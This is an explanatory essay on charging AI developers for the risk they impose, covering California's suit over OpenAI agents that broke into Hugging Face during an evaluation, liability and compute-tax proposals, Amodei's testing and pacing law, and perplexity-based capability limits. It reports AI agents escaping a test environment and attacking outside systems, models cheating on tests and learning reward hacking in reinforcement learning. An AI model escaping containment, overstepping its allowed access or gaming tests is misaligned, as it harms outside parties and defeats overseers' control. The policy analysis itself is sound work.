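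### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over this and similar incidents. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to people who use ChatGPT, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Bonta's case also concerns people who may never have used an OpenAI product, whose position is much like that of pedestrians near heavy vehicles.

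California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The first bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it kept its experiments under strict control. The second covers conduct that endangers the community as a whole. A nuisance claim can succeed even if the people at risk aren't OpenAI's customers.

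Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He argues that people who rely on connected computers shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which describes an external cost well. At a press conference, he said that nobody should build or test dangerous things without safeguards, and that the law is the same "whether it's a car or a toy" (quoted in Barmann (2026), *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The law does apply that rule to a car with faulty brakes, but not to a car's weight.

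The suit is for court-ordered changes, civil penalties and any profits from the risky practices, but not damages for victims. The penalties could be tiny, because the Unfair Competition Law caps them at $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counts as one violation, the maximum is a little over $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counts each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. Even so, the court-ordered changes and the loss of profits would probably matter more to OpenAI.

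OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Pusateri's point about other labs may help OpenAI argue that it was as careful as a reasonable developer, but it doesn't reduce the danger to outsiders.

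The case is still in its first weeks. Bonta wrote in a November 22 newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but no court has tested that claim yet.

### Whether building a more capable model can be negligent

Bonta objects mainly to how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public. OpenAI could meet most of his objections by improving containment and monitoring, even while testing more capable models. Traffic law has a similar gap, because a driver pays for speeding but not for driving a heavier vehicle.

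The gap may be smaller for AI. Courts hold drivers of all vehicles to one standard, but AI developers have written that more capable models need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires stricter ones for models rated Critical than for those rated High. If a company ignores its own policy, a plaintiff can use that policy as evidence of carelessness, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

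Some danger remains even after a developer has taken every reasonable precaution. If no reasonable precaution would have prevented an accident, the developer was negligent only if it shouldn't have built or run the model at all. Four advocacy groups came close to arguing that developers shouldn't when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together on November 12. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, and that they "must be stopped". Suing all five avoids the objection that California is singling out one company.

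A judge who agreed with the groups would have to decide how much capability is too much. Courts have little experience with that question and may prefer to leave it to lawmakers. The groups are also asking for a court order rather than damages, so winning would not make the companies pay for past harm.

### Tracing the harm to one developer

After a car crash, police can usually tell which vehicles were involved. The Hugging Face break-in was almost as easy to trace once people knew about it, because the agents came from OpenAI's own research environment. But OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed, perhaps nobody could have sued.

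Crimes by a developer's customers are harder to trace. Suppose a thief uses AI to break into a hospital's computers. Investigators may never learn which model he used. He may also have used one company's model to find the flaw and another's to write the attack. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, its developer would have no record of what he did. Even with a complete record, a court might hold only the thief responsible.

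A plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If a thief used one of three AI models, and each is equally likely to have been the one, the chance is one in three for each developer, so none of them pays. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1980, when women harmed by a drug couldn't tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. It allowed them to collect from each maker in proportion to its share of the market, which was reasonable because the pills were all the same. AI models have different safeguards, so dividing the damages by market share would charge a careful developer as much per customer as a careless one.

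### Who could pay for a large accident

Frontier developers can pay for accidents that would bankrupt almost any driver. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance didn't fully cover. At $10.7 million per death, the value Duong and Scott used for car crashes, $1.5 billion would cover about 140 deaths, and an accident that killed a million people would cost $10.7 trillion.

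Before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that an AI catastrophe might do more damage than all the world's insurers together could cover. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners cite this warning, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers might lack the expertise as well as the money.

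Car insurers learn from huge numbers of crashes. If a million drivers each have a 3.65 percent chance of a crash in a year and their crashes are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 36,500 crashes and will almost always see between 36,000 and 37,000. An insurer of AI has no such record. Its customers may also all depend on the same model, so it could go years with hardly any claims and then receive claims from all of them at once.

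Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Others sell narrow cover. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a product, designed by the startup Armilla, that covers businesses for losses from poorly performing chatbots and other AI tools.

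These policies are mainly for businesses that use AI, so they put little direct pressure on frontier developers, but they could still help indirectly. An insurer that covers a chatbot's mistakes has a reason to test the chatbot first and charge more if it is unreliable, which would make safer models more attractive to buyers. If a policy excludes harm caused by AI, the business may also choose its AI more carefully, but it may then be unable to pay the people its AI harms.

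### Charging for near misses

In 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a solution to the payment problem. He would apply strict liability to the most dangerous AI development, as courts already do to blasting with explosives. Developers would have to pay for the harm they cause, however careful they had been. He would also require them to carry insurance, with higher minimum coverage for more dangerous systems.

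His most unusual idea concerns punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. A court would award them when a company causes an accident it can pay for, and that accident reveals that the company was also risking one that nobody could pay for or insure. Suppose, for example, that a company has assets of $100 billion, and its tests of new models carry two risks to other people.

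| | Yearly chance | Harm to others | Average harm per year | What the company pays on average under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 10% | $50 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $100 million | $10 million |

The company imposes $105 million of harm a year on average but expects to pay only $15 million, because a catastrophe can't cost it more than the $100 billion it has. Suppose safer tests would remove both risks for $40 million a year. The tests would be worth buying for society, but the company would save only $15 million, so it wouldn't buy them.

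Under Weil's proposal, courts would collect the missing $90 million a year through punitive damages for the smaller accidents. These happen about once in ten years, so the court would add $900 million each time. The company would then expect to pay the full $105 million a year, and the safer tests would be well worth their cost.

One problem is that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe. In the example, the punitive damages would be $9 billion if the chance were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and $90 million if it were 1 in 100,000. A jury could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. But any rule that accounts for catastrophes requires a guess about their chance, and leaving them out has the same effect as assuming that chance is zero.

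American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop. The punitive damages in the example are also 18 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that a ratio of ten or more would rarely be constitutional.

The proposal also works only if the measures that prevent small accidents prevent catastrophes too. If the company found a cheap way to stop only the small accidents, it would avoid $95 million of its expected yearly payments while still imposing $100 million a year in catastrophic risk. It might also hide its accidents to avoid a $900 million penalty, so courts would need a separate rule requiring companies to report them.

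Anthropic warned in its filing that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes. Liability would make the developers it covers pay for skipping such tests, which should reduce the advantage of a careless American rival. But American courts would struggle to collect from a foreign company such as Z.ai, so strict liability might shift some business to developers beyond its reach.

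### Accidents that leave nobody to collect

Ordinary liability gets weaker as the harm gets larger. The company in the example loses its whole $100 billion whether a catastrophe costs other people $200 billion or $1 trillion. A precaution that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion would save other people $800 billion but would save the company nothing.

Liability therefore suits transferred risk, at least when a victim can identify the developer and the developer can afford to pay. The Hugging Face break-in appears to meet both conditions, but a catastrophe that everyone shares may meet neither. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After an existential catastrophe, there might be no plaintiffs, court or company left. The threat of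 a lawsuit would also give the company little extra reason to avoid such an event, since it would already stand to lose everything.

Weil's proposal can reach even this kind of risk, because the developer would pay punitive damages after a smaller accident, while the company and the courts still exist. But the proposal depends on that smaller accident happening first, whereas a tax could be collected before any harm. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, the developer will have paid nothing for the risk.

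## Charging AI developers for the risk they impose

To set a charge in advance, a government needs an estimate of the harm. Anderson and Auffhammer's calculation of the yearly cost of a heavier vehicle is a useful model because it multiplies just four numbers. Researchers have measured all four for cars, but the most important one is still a guess for AI.

### From a vehicle fee to an AI fee

In the AI version, a serious incident, such as AI agents escaping from a test, plays the part of a crash. The yearly fee is

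added chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe, per unit of capability × units of capability above a baseline × yearly chance of a serious incident × value of the loss to others.

Suppose a developer's model is 5 units above the baseline, and each unit adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. The developer has a 10 percent chance of a serious incident each year, and a catastrophe would cost other people $1 trillion. All these numbers are invented. The fee is then

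0.001 × 5 × 0.1 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $500 million a year.

The first number is the least certain. The next table varies it a hundredfold and keeps the others the same.

| Added chance of catastrophe per unit of capability | Yearly fee |
|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $50 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | $500 million |
| 1 percentage point | $5 billion |

The lowest fee is a thirtieth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement, and it might have little effect on a frontier developer. The highest fee is more than three times the settlement and might stop a project. By comparison, estimates for cars from older and newer crash data differ only by a factor of about two.

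| Term | Cars | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk per unit | 0.11 percentage points per 1,000 pounds, from millions of crash records | No accepted estimate |
| Units above a baseline | Pounds above the lightest mass-produced car | No accepted unit or baseline |
| Yearly chance of a crash or incident | 3.65 percent, from counts of crashes and registered vehicles | Some incident counts, but no agreed definition |
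| Value of the loss | $5.8 million per death | The same method works for some deaths, but not for human extinction |

Economists who need a number for the danger of AI rely on other people's judgments. Gan uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also tries 25 percent, and says neither figure is an estimate. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, start from the median answer in Grace's 2022 survey, about a 10 percent risk to human existence, and double it to include lesser disasters.

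A government could respond by charging only the amount nearly everyone accepts. Faivre and Cen note that a tax set below the true harm still raises money and distorts the market less. In the example, the fee would be $50 million. But if the highest estimate were correct, the developer would pay for 1 percent of the harm.

The baseline above which developers pay is also hard to choose. It can stay fixed for cars, but a commenter on the forum post *Data Taxation A Proposal for Slowing Down AGI Progress* argues that the first AI company to reach a new level of capability creates more risk than the companies that follow. One solution would be to set the baseline at the level of the best model that anyone can download. This would work better for deliberate misuse than for accidents, because accidents increase with the number of users regardless of which company came first.

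The fee per unit of capability may also need to rise as capability increases. A vehicle's danger to others increases almost linearly with its weight, so one rate per pound is enough. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger from AI comes in the second half of the progression from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field. If that is right, a flat rate would charge too much for early gains in capability and too little for later ones.

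### Using compute to measure capability

A government can measure the compute used to train an AI model, much as it can weigh a truck. Some laws already use this measure to decide which developers have extra duties. California's threshold is 10^26 operations in training. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. A threshold can be fairly crude if it only decides who must file reports, but a charge has to be more accurate because every error overcharges a developer or leaves some of the risk uncharged.

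The biggest problem with charging by compute is that better methods can produce the same capability with less of it. Suppose the government charges $1 million for every 10^24 operations used in training. A developer whose model takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations owes $160 million. If the compute needed halves every year (an invented rate), a developer that trains an equally capable model three years later owes $20 million. The compute needed would fall below California's threshold after one year and below the European one by the fifth.

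A government could raise the rate every year to keep up, but a single rate would still charge developers with better methods less for equally dangerous models. The fuel tax has the same flaw with heavy diesel and electric cars. It encourages carmakers to build heavy cars that use less fuel, and a compute charge would similarly encourage developers to find methods that need less compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) presents that incentive as the purpose of a tax on computer operations, which is meant to penalize inefficiency. The same incentive is a weakness in a charge on risk, because developers can avoid the charge without reducing the danger.

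Compute also has diminishing returns, so a charge might slow development by less than it reduces compute. Gan assumes that four times as much research compute doubles the pace of progress. In his scenario, halving the share of compute that goes to research would lengthen the last stretch of development from 18 months to about 22.

Where the government puts the meter matters too. Faivre and Cen compare several places:

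- A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, would be easy to add to customers' bills, but would miss most of the work of building new models.
- A tax on rented computing would reach training, but a large developer could avoid it by building its own data center.
- A tax on the electricity that data centers use would reach everything, including computing that has nothing to do with AI.

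The electricity tax seems the most practical of the three for catastrophic risk, since a token tax would not cover a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

None of these meters shows what a developer does with the compute. A developer can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, test whether a model obeys its instructions, or train a model to write computer viruses. Some uses of compute make AI safer, whereas extra weight on a vehicle always adds to the force of a crash.

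### Proposals that tax AI for other reasons

Most recent proposals for AI taxes are about jobs and public money. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues that very capable AI could erode governments' tax bases and lower living standards, and contrasts these economic risks with the dangers from AI capabilities that most safety research covers. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, opposes a compute tax mainly on the expectation that AI will create jobs by raising productivity. Even if that is correct, it doesn't settle whether developers should pay for the risk of a catastrophe.

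Faivre and Cen do discuss catastrophic risk, but for the dangers of large models they suggest taxing unusually high profits. They think thresholds based on model size are brittle because firms can restructure to stay just below them. A profit tax is harder to avoid in this way. But a careful developer would pay as much as an equally profitable careless one, so the tax would raise money without giving either a reason to reduce the danger.

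The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use also leaves less to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. This is a problem for a government that wants both. But a corrective charge on AI, like one on vehicle weight, can make those who impose a risk pay for it even if it changes few of their decisions.

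### When expensive compute makes AI less safe

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects safety. In the model, competing developers buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which prevents a disaster that would hurt them all. A higher price makes them buy less for both purposes. Whether this is good depends on how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

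They call that difficulty θ. If θ is 2, a 1 percent increase in performance lowers safety by about 2 percent unless the developer spends more on it. When developers are identical, a higher price improves safety only if

θ > α/β,

where α is how strongly safety responds to compute and β is how strongly performance does. If both are 0.5, θ has to be above 1. In the following example, a developer starts with a 90 percent chance of not causing a disaster, and a higher price makes it halve its compute for both purposes.

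| θ | Chance of causing no disaster, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 88% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 93% |

The charge improves safety when θ is 2, because the loss of performance reduces risk by more than the loss of safety research increases it, but it reduces safety when θ is 0.5. Nobody knows the real value of θ. Jensen and colleagues mention evidence from 2022 that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they get larger. This suggests that θ could be low, but harmless answers from a chatbot are weak evidence about preventing a catastrophe.

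The model assumes that the prize stays the same however capable the winning system is, and that no developer can drop out. Its results come from solving many numerical cases rather than from a proof. Still, it shows that a charge on all compute can reduce safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the effect of limiting resources depends on the size of the market.

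A charge on the risk itself would avoid this problem, but it might not end the race, because developers would still want to take business from their rivals. In Gan's model, each of three companies bears only a third of the risk that its speed adds to the group. Gan compares the risk when they race with the risk when all three follow the same slower pace. His results imply that charging each company for the other two-thirds would remove about 80 percent of the difference if racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and 60 to 70 percent if it carries a 75 percent chance. Competition for customers accounts for the rest. These figures leave out harm to the public, and a charge that included it would be much larger and might slow the companies further.

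### A tax on a technology that may prove dangerous

Acemoglu and Lensman consider the businesses that use a new technology rather than the developers that build it. The technology makes the economy grow faster, but it may have disastrous uses. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster seem less likely. If one does come, some industries will be unable to return to the old technology, so it is better to adopt the new one gradually while learning how likely a disaster is. Businesses adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

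The tax that corrects for the risk AI developers impose on others resembles the weight fee for heavy vehicles. It equals the chance of a disaster, times the chance that an industry is stuck with the technology, times the damage that businesses ignore, summed over all future years.

Their numerical example includes a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen, a rate of arrival of 5 percent a year if it is going to happen, and a 50 percent chance of being stuck. It discounts future losses at 4 percent a year, and the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year. Take an industry where a disaster would do yearly damage worth four times its output, half of which businesses would bear themselves. The damage they ignore is twice the output, so the tax, as a share of yearly output, is

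0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 2 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026) = 0.71.

If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, the tax rises to five times the industry's output, which amounts to a ban. Faster improvement raises the tax because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when things go wrong. The same assumption leads them to conclude that society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. In their example, full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

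The right tax differs between industries, and a single rate may fail. Disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so the businesses that do the most harm could be the most willing to pay. Acemoglu and Lensman would keep the most dangerous uses off the market until a set date and tax the rest. Their proposal assumes that people learn about the danger just by waiting. If people learn mainly by using the technology, they will learn less during a long delay.

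### A price or a limit

A government that charges developers a price per unit doesn't know how many units they will use, and one that limits the number of units doesn't know what the limit will cost developers. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) summarizes the economist Martin Weitzman's classic result that a limit is better when a small error in the price would cause a large and harmful change in the number of units used.

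For example, suppose the first unit of training compute is worth about $10 million to a developer, and each further unit is worth $0.1 million less. A charge of $8 million a unit leads the developer to use 20 units. If the government has underestimated the value of every unit by just $1 million, the developer uses 30. With a weight fee on cars, an error like this would lead people to buy somewhat heavier cars, and the government could raise the fee the next year. But if the danger of losing control of an AI system jumps at 25 units, the same error could cause a catastrophe. A limit of 20 units would prevent the catastrophe, though the developer would lose the benefit of the other 10 units if the danger turned out not to exist.

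Developers may be more optimistic than everyone else, which Guerreiro and colleagues find is another reason to prefer direct control. Suppose a release would earn a developer $50 million. The developer expects it to do $20 million of harm to others, but society expects $100 million. If the government bills the developer after the harm occurs, the developer expects to pay $20 million and releases the system. An advance tax of $100 million would prevent the release.

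But the developer must also decide how many people to test the system on before release, and even an advance tax fails to correct that decision. The right rate depends on what the developer privately believes, and developers would exaggerate their worries to pay less. With one rate for everybody, some would test on too many people and others on too few. In the model, the best policy is for the regulator to limit the size of the test and then approve or forbid the release.

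This result assumes that the regulator acts on society's view of the danger and that a developer can undo an early release. The second assumption fails in the worst cases, because nobody can recall a model that has escaped or that people have downloaded. A regulator that overestimated the danger could also block a useful system.

The economist Joshua Gans finds that rules applied after harm occurs, especially liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. That seems right for harms from which people can learn about the technology, but not for catastrophes that liability can't address.

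A charge and a ceiling can also work together. A developer could pay for each unit of compute or capability up to a ceiling that it could not pay to exceed. The charge would discourage risks that are worth taking only because others bear the harm, and the ceiling would protect against a charge set at the wrong level. The ceiling would still need a unit, such as compute or perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

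### Smaller rivals, other countries and safety budgets

A fee of $500 million a year for every frontier developer would hurt a small company more than a large one. A charge per unit of compute would be fairer, since a company that trained smaller models would pay less. Two companies with equally dangerous models should owe the same amount even if one has much less revenue, just as a pickup is equally dangerous whether its driver is rich or poor.

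Weakening the smaller company could make the race safer or more dangerous. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, if extra performance makes safety much harder, giving the stronger developer an advantage can help, because it then feels less pressure and spends more on safety. If extra performance makes safety only slightly harder, a bigger gap mainly pushes the weaker developer to neglect safety. Faivre and Cen also warn that large companies may use their influence to shape the tax to protect themselves and shift costs to smaller ones.

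Developers could also move abroad. If a data center leaves Virginia to avoid a tax on electricity, its demands on the power grid leave with it. But the move doesn't reduce the risk of a catastrophe that affects everyone, and the state loses both the revenue and some of its ability to inspect. Taxing AI services where customers buy them would also reach foreign developers, but would miss models that companies keep for themselves. Faivre and Cen think that coordination between governments would reduce the problem. Frontier developers need huge amounts of power and many specialized chips, so they might find it harder to move than a company that only has to transfer its patents.

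The most serious objection may be that a charge could cut into safety budgets. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an AI company at full speed uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety research. A charge on all compute would make the safety research more expensive too. The government could tax only capability research, but then companies would relabel their work. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training or running a model, but that capability and safety research are harder to tell apart, and some safety research also makes models more capable.

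The revenue could pay for more safety research. In 2025, the economist Charles Jones raised the question of using a tax on AI chips this way. In Gan's scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent, while customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period. Gan assumes that safety research reliably produces knowledge that reduces every later danger, and the benefit would be smaller if the research is much less effective than that.

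### Rebates for demonstrated safety

A government could keep the charge and return part of it to developers that show their systems are safer. Faivre and Cen describe a version in which a company pays less if its models do well on public safety tests. This lowers the first number in the fee formula, the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe.

Suppose a developer owes $500 million a year, and new safeguards would cut the risk it imposes by 80 percent at a cost of $150 million a year. Without a rebate, the developer would pay for the safeguards and still owe the full charge. With a rebate proportional to the reduction in risk, it would get $400 million back, saving $250 million after paying for the safeguards. The rebate also corrects some of the errors that come from basing the charge on compute, since two developers with the same compute would pay different amounts if one had much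 better safeguards.

The danger is still uncertain, however. If the government had used the lowest estimate, the charge would be $50 million, and the $40 million rebate would not cover the safeguards. But a regulator can compare safeguards without knowing the overall chance of a catastrophe, for example by testing how often each developer's agents get out of a closed computer system.

Developers would try to pass the tests without becoming safer, so the regulator would have to change the tests often and watch for cheating. The regulator couldn't replace the tests by waiting to see whether a developer causes a catastrophe. The developer in the example has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing one each year, so it would probably go ten years without one whether or not it had the safeguards. Smaller incidents would be more informative, if developers had to report them.

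Rebates also have to be large enough to change what developers do. A company that expects to earn billions from an early release might give up a $400 million rebate to save a few months of testing. If the regulator thinks the untested model could cause irreversible harm, it would do better to require the same tests before release.

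## Agreed limits on capability and required testing

A developer can pay a charge and still build a model that could do irreversible harm. On November 30, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed rules that a company could not avoid by paying. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law that would require outside testing, like crash tests for vehicles, and would slow the use of new models to build stronger ones. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, want developers to agree on how capable their models may become, which is closer to a weight limit.

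### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei thinks AI developers should slow down enough to keep their systems under control, but not stop. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Amodei had given his reasons in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face break-in also worried him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misguided but more capable group of agents might take over computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. They can learn much more from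 today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two would be well worth having.

The law he has in mind has five parts, most of which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
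- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Cars are crash-tested before they go on sale, which is early enough because a vehicle still in the factory endangers hardly anyone. An AI model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did during an evaluation, so Amodei's rules would start with training.

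The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people involved. If a new model has a hidden fault, such as a habit of cheating on tests, it might pass the fault on to its successor. The wait gives people time to look for such faults first.

Congress may consider such a law in 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever passes.

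### One rule for every American developer

As an invented example, suppose two equally advanced companies each need 180 days to build a new generation of models. A 90-day wait adds only 45 days per generation, because they can keep working with their older models in the meantime. If only one company waits, after 900 days it has built four generations and its rival has built five. If both wait, they have each built four and neither has fallen behind the other.

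A company deciding alone must therefore choose between keeping up and falling behind. If a law makes both companies wait, the race slows and neither falls behind the other, which a company worried about losing control of its models may well prefer. It can sincerely support a rule it wouldn't follow alone, just as both drivers in the earlier example would gain if both bought light cars.

The law would still need a penalty that outweighs the value of cheating, because a company that secretly skipped the wait would get a model generation ahead of its rival. Someone also has to catch violations, and while outsiders can't see which model a company's researchers are using, an evaluator working inside the company could. Amodei compares this arrangement with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees.

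Companies could instead sign a contract, one of the commitment devices in the race models, but it would bind only those that signed it. Amodei argues that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

Anthropic has taken some of these steps alone. It waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei suggests for everyone. The gap would make sense if a company can be somewhat cautious alone and more cautious when its rivals have to match it.

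### A limit measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. They worry that people might be unable to control even an AI with perfectly good aims if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

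They would set the first limit according to whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not say where that limit should be, who would check on developers or what would happen to those that broke the rules.

They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He reasons that most modern AI methods draw on the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a huge body of text, so progress in prediction is the thing to track.

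To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text it has never seen and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. Suppose the next two words are "hot soup". The model gave "hot" a probability of 1/2 and then gave "soup" 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/16, the same as if the model had given each word 1/4. The perplexity is 1 divided by that typical probability, or 4. The model was about as unsure as someone picking from four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For a text of n words, the formula is

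perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the correct word.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. A lower loss means better prediction. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of Pachocki's figures. The second column of the table converts them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

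| Loss | Perplexity | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Future models, from which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

The differences in loss look small compared with the change in what the models can do. Nobody can work out from a loss of 0.70 what a model will be able to do, or how dangerous it will be. Pachocki acknowledges this, and also that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. If the lowest possible loss is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the loss that better training could remove. If it is 0.20, the same step removes about a tenth.

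Perplexity has an advantage over the compute thresholds in current laws, because a pretraining method that needs less compute doesn't worsen the model's perplexity.

### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's loss figures and three objections to using loss as a limit. Developers train a model in two main stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, writing code and following instructions. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures only pretraining.

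Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to the idea of an AI speed limit, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

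OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time. Such a limit would matter more now, because pretraining has improved a great deal since GPT-5.2.

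Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov compared models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, newer ones were better, and they improved 52 percent as fast as the best open models overall. If that held for frontier developers under a limit, a year's progress would take about 23 months, with a margin of error from 16 to 34 months. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

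Kaplan's second objection is that cheating would be easy. A developer could, at almost no cost, change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest the extreme case of a very capable model built without the letter Z, which would predict ordinary English badly and could pass for a weaker model.

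Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. In reinforcement learning, models practice on thousands of tasks, and a model may learn to cheat if a flaw in a task rewards cheating. Anthropic has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

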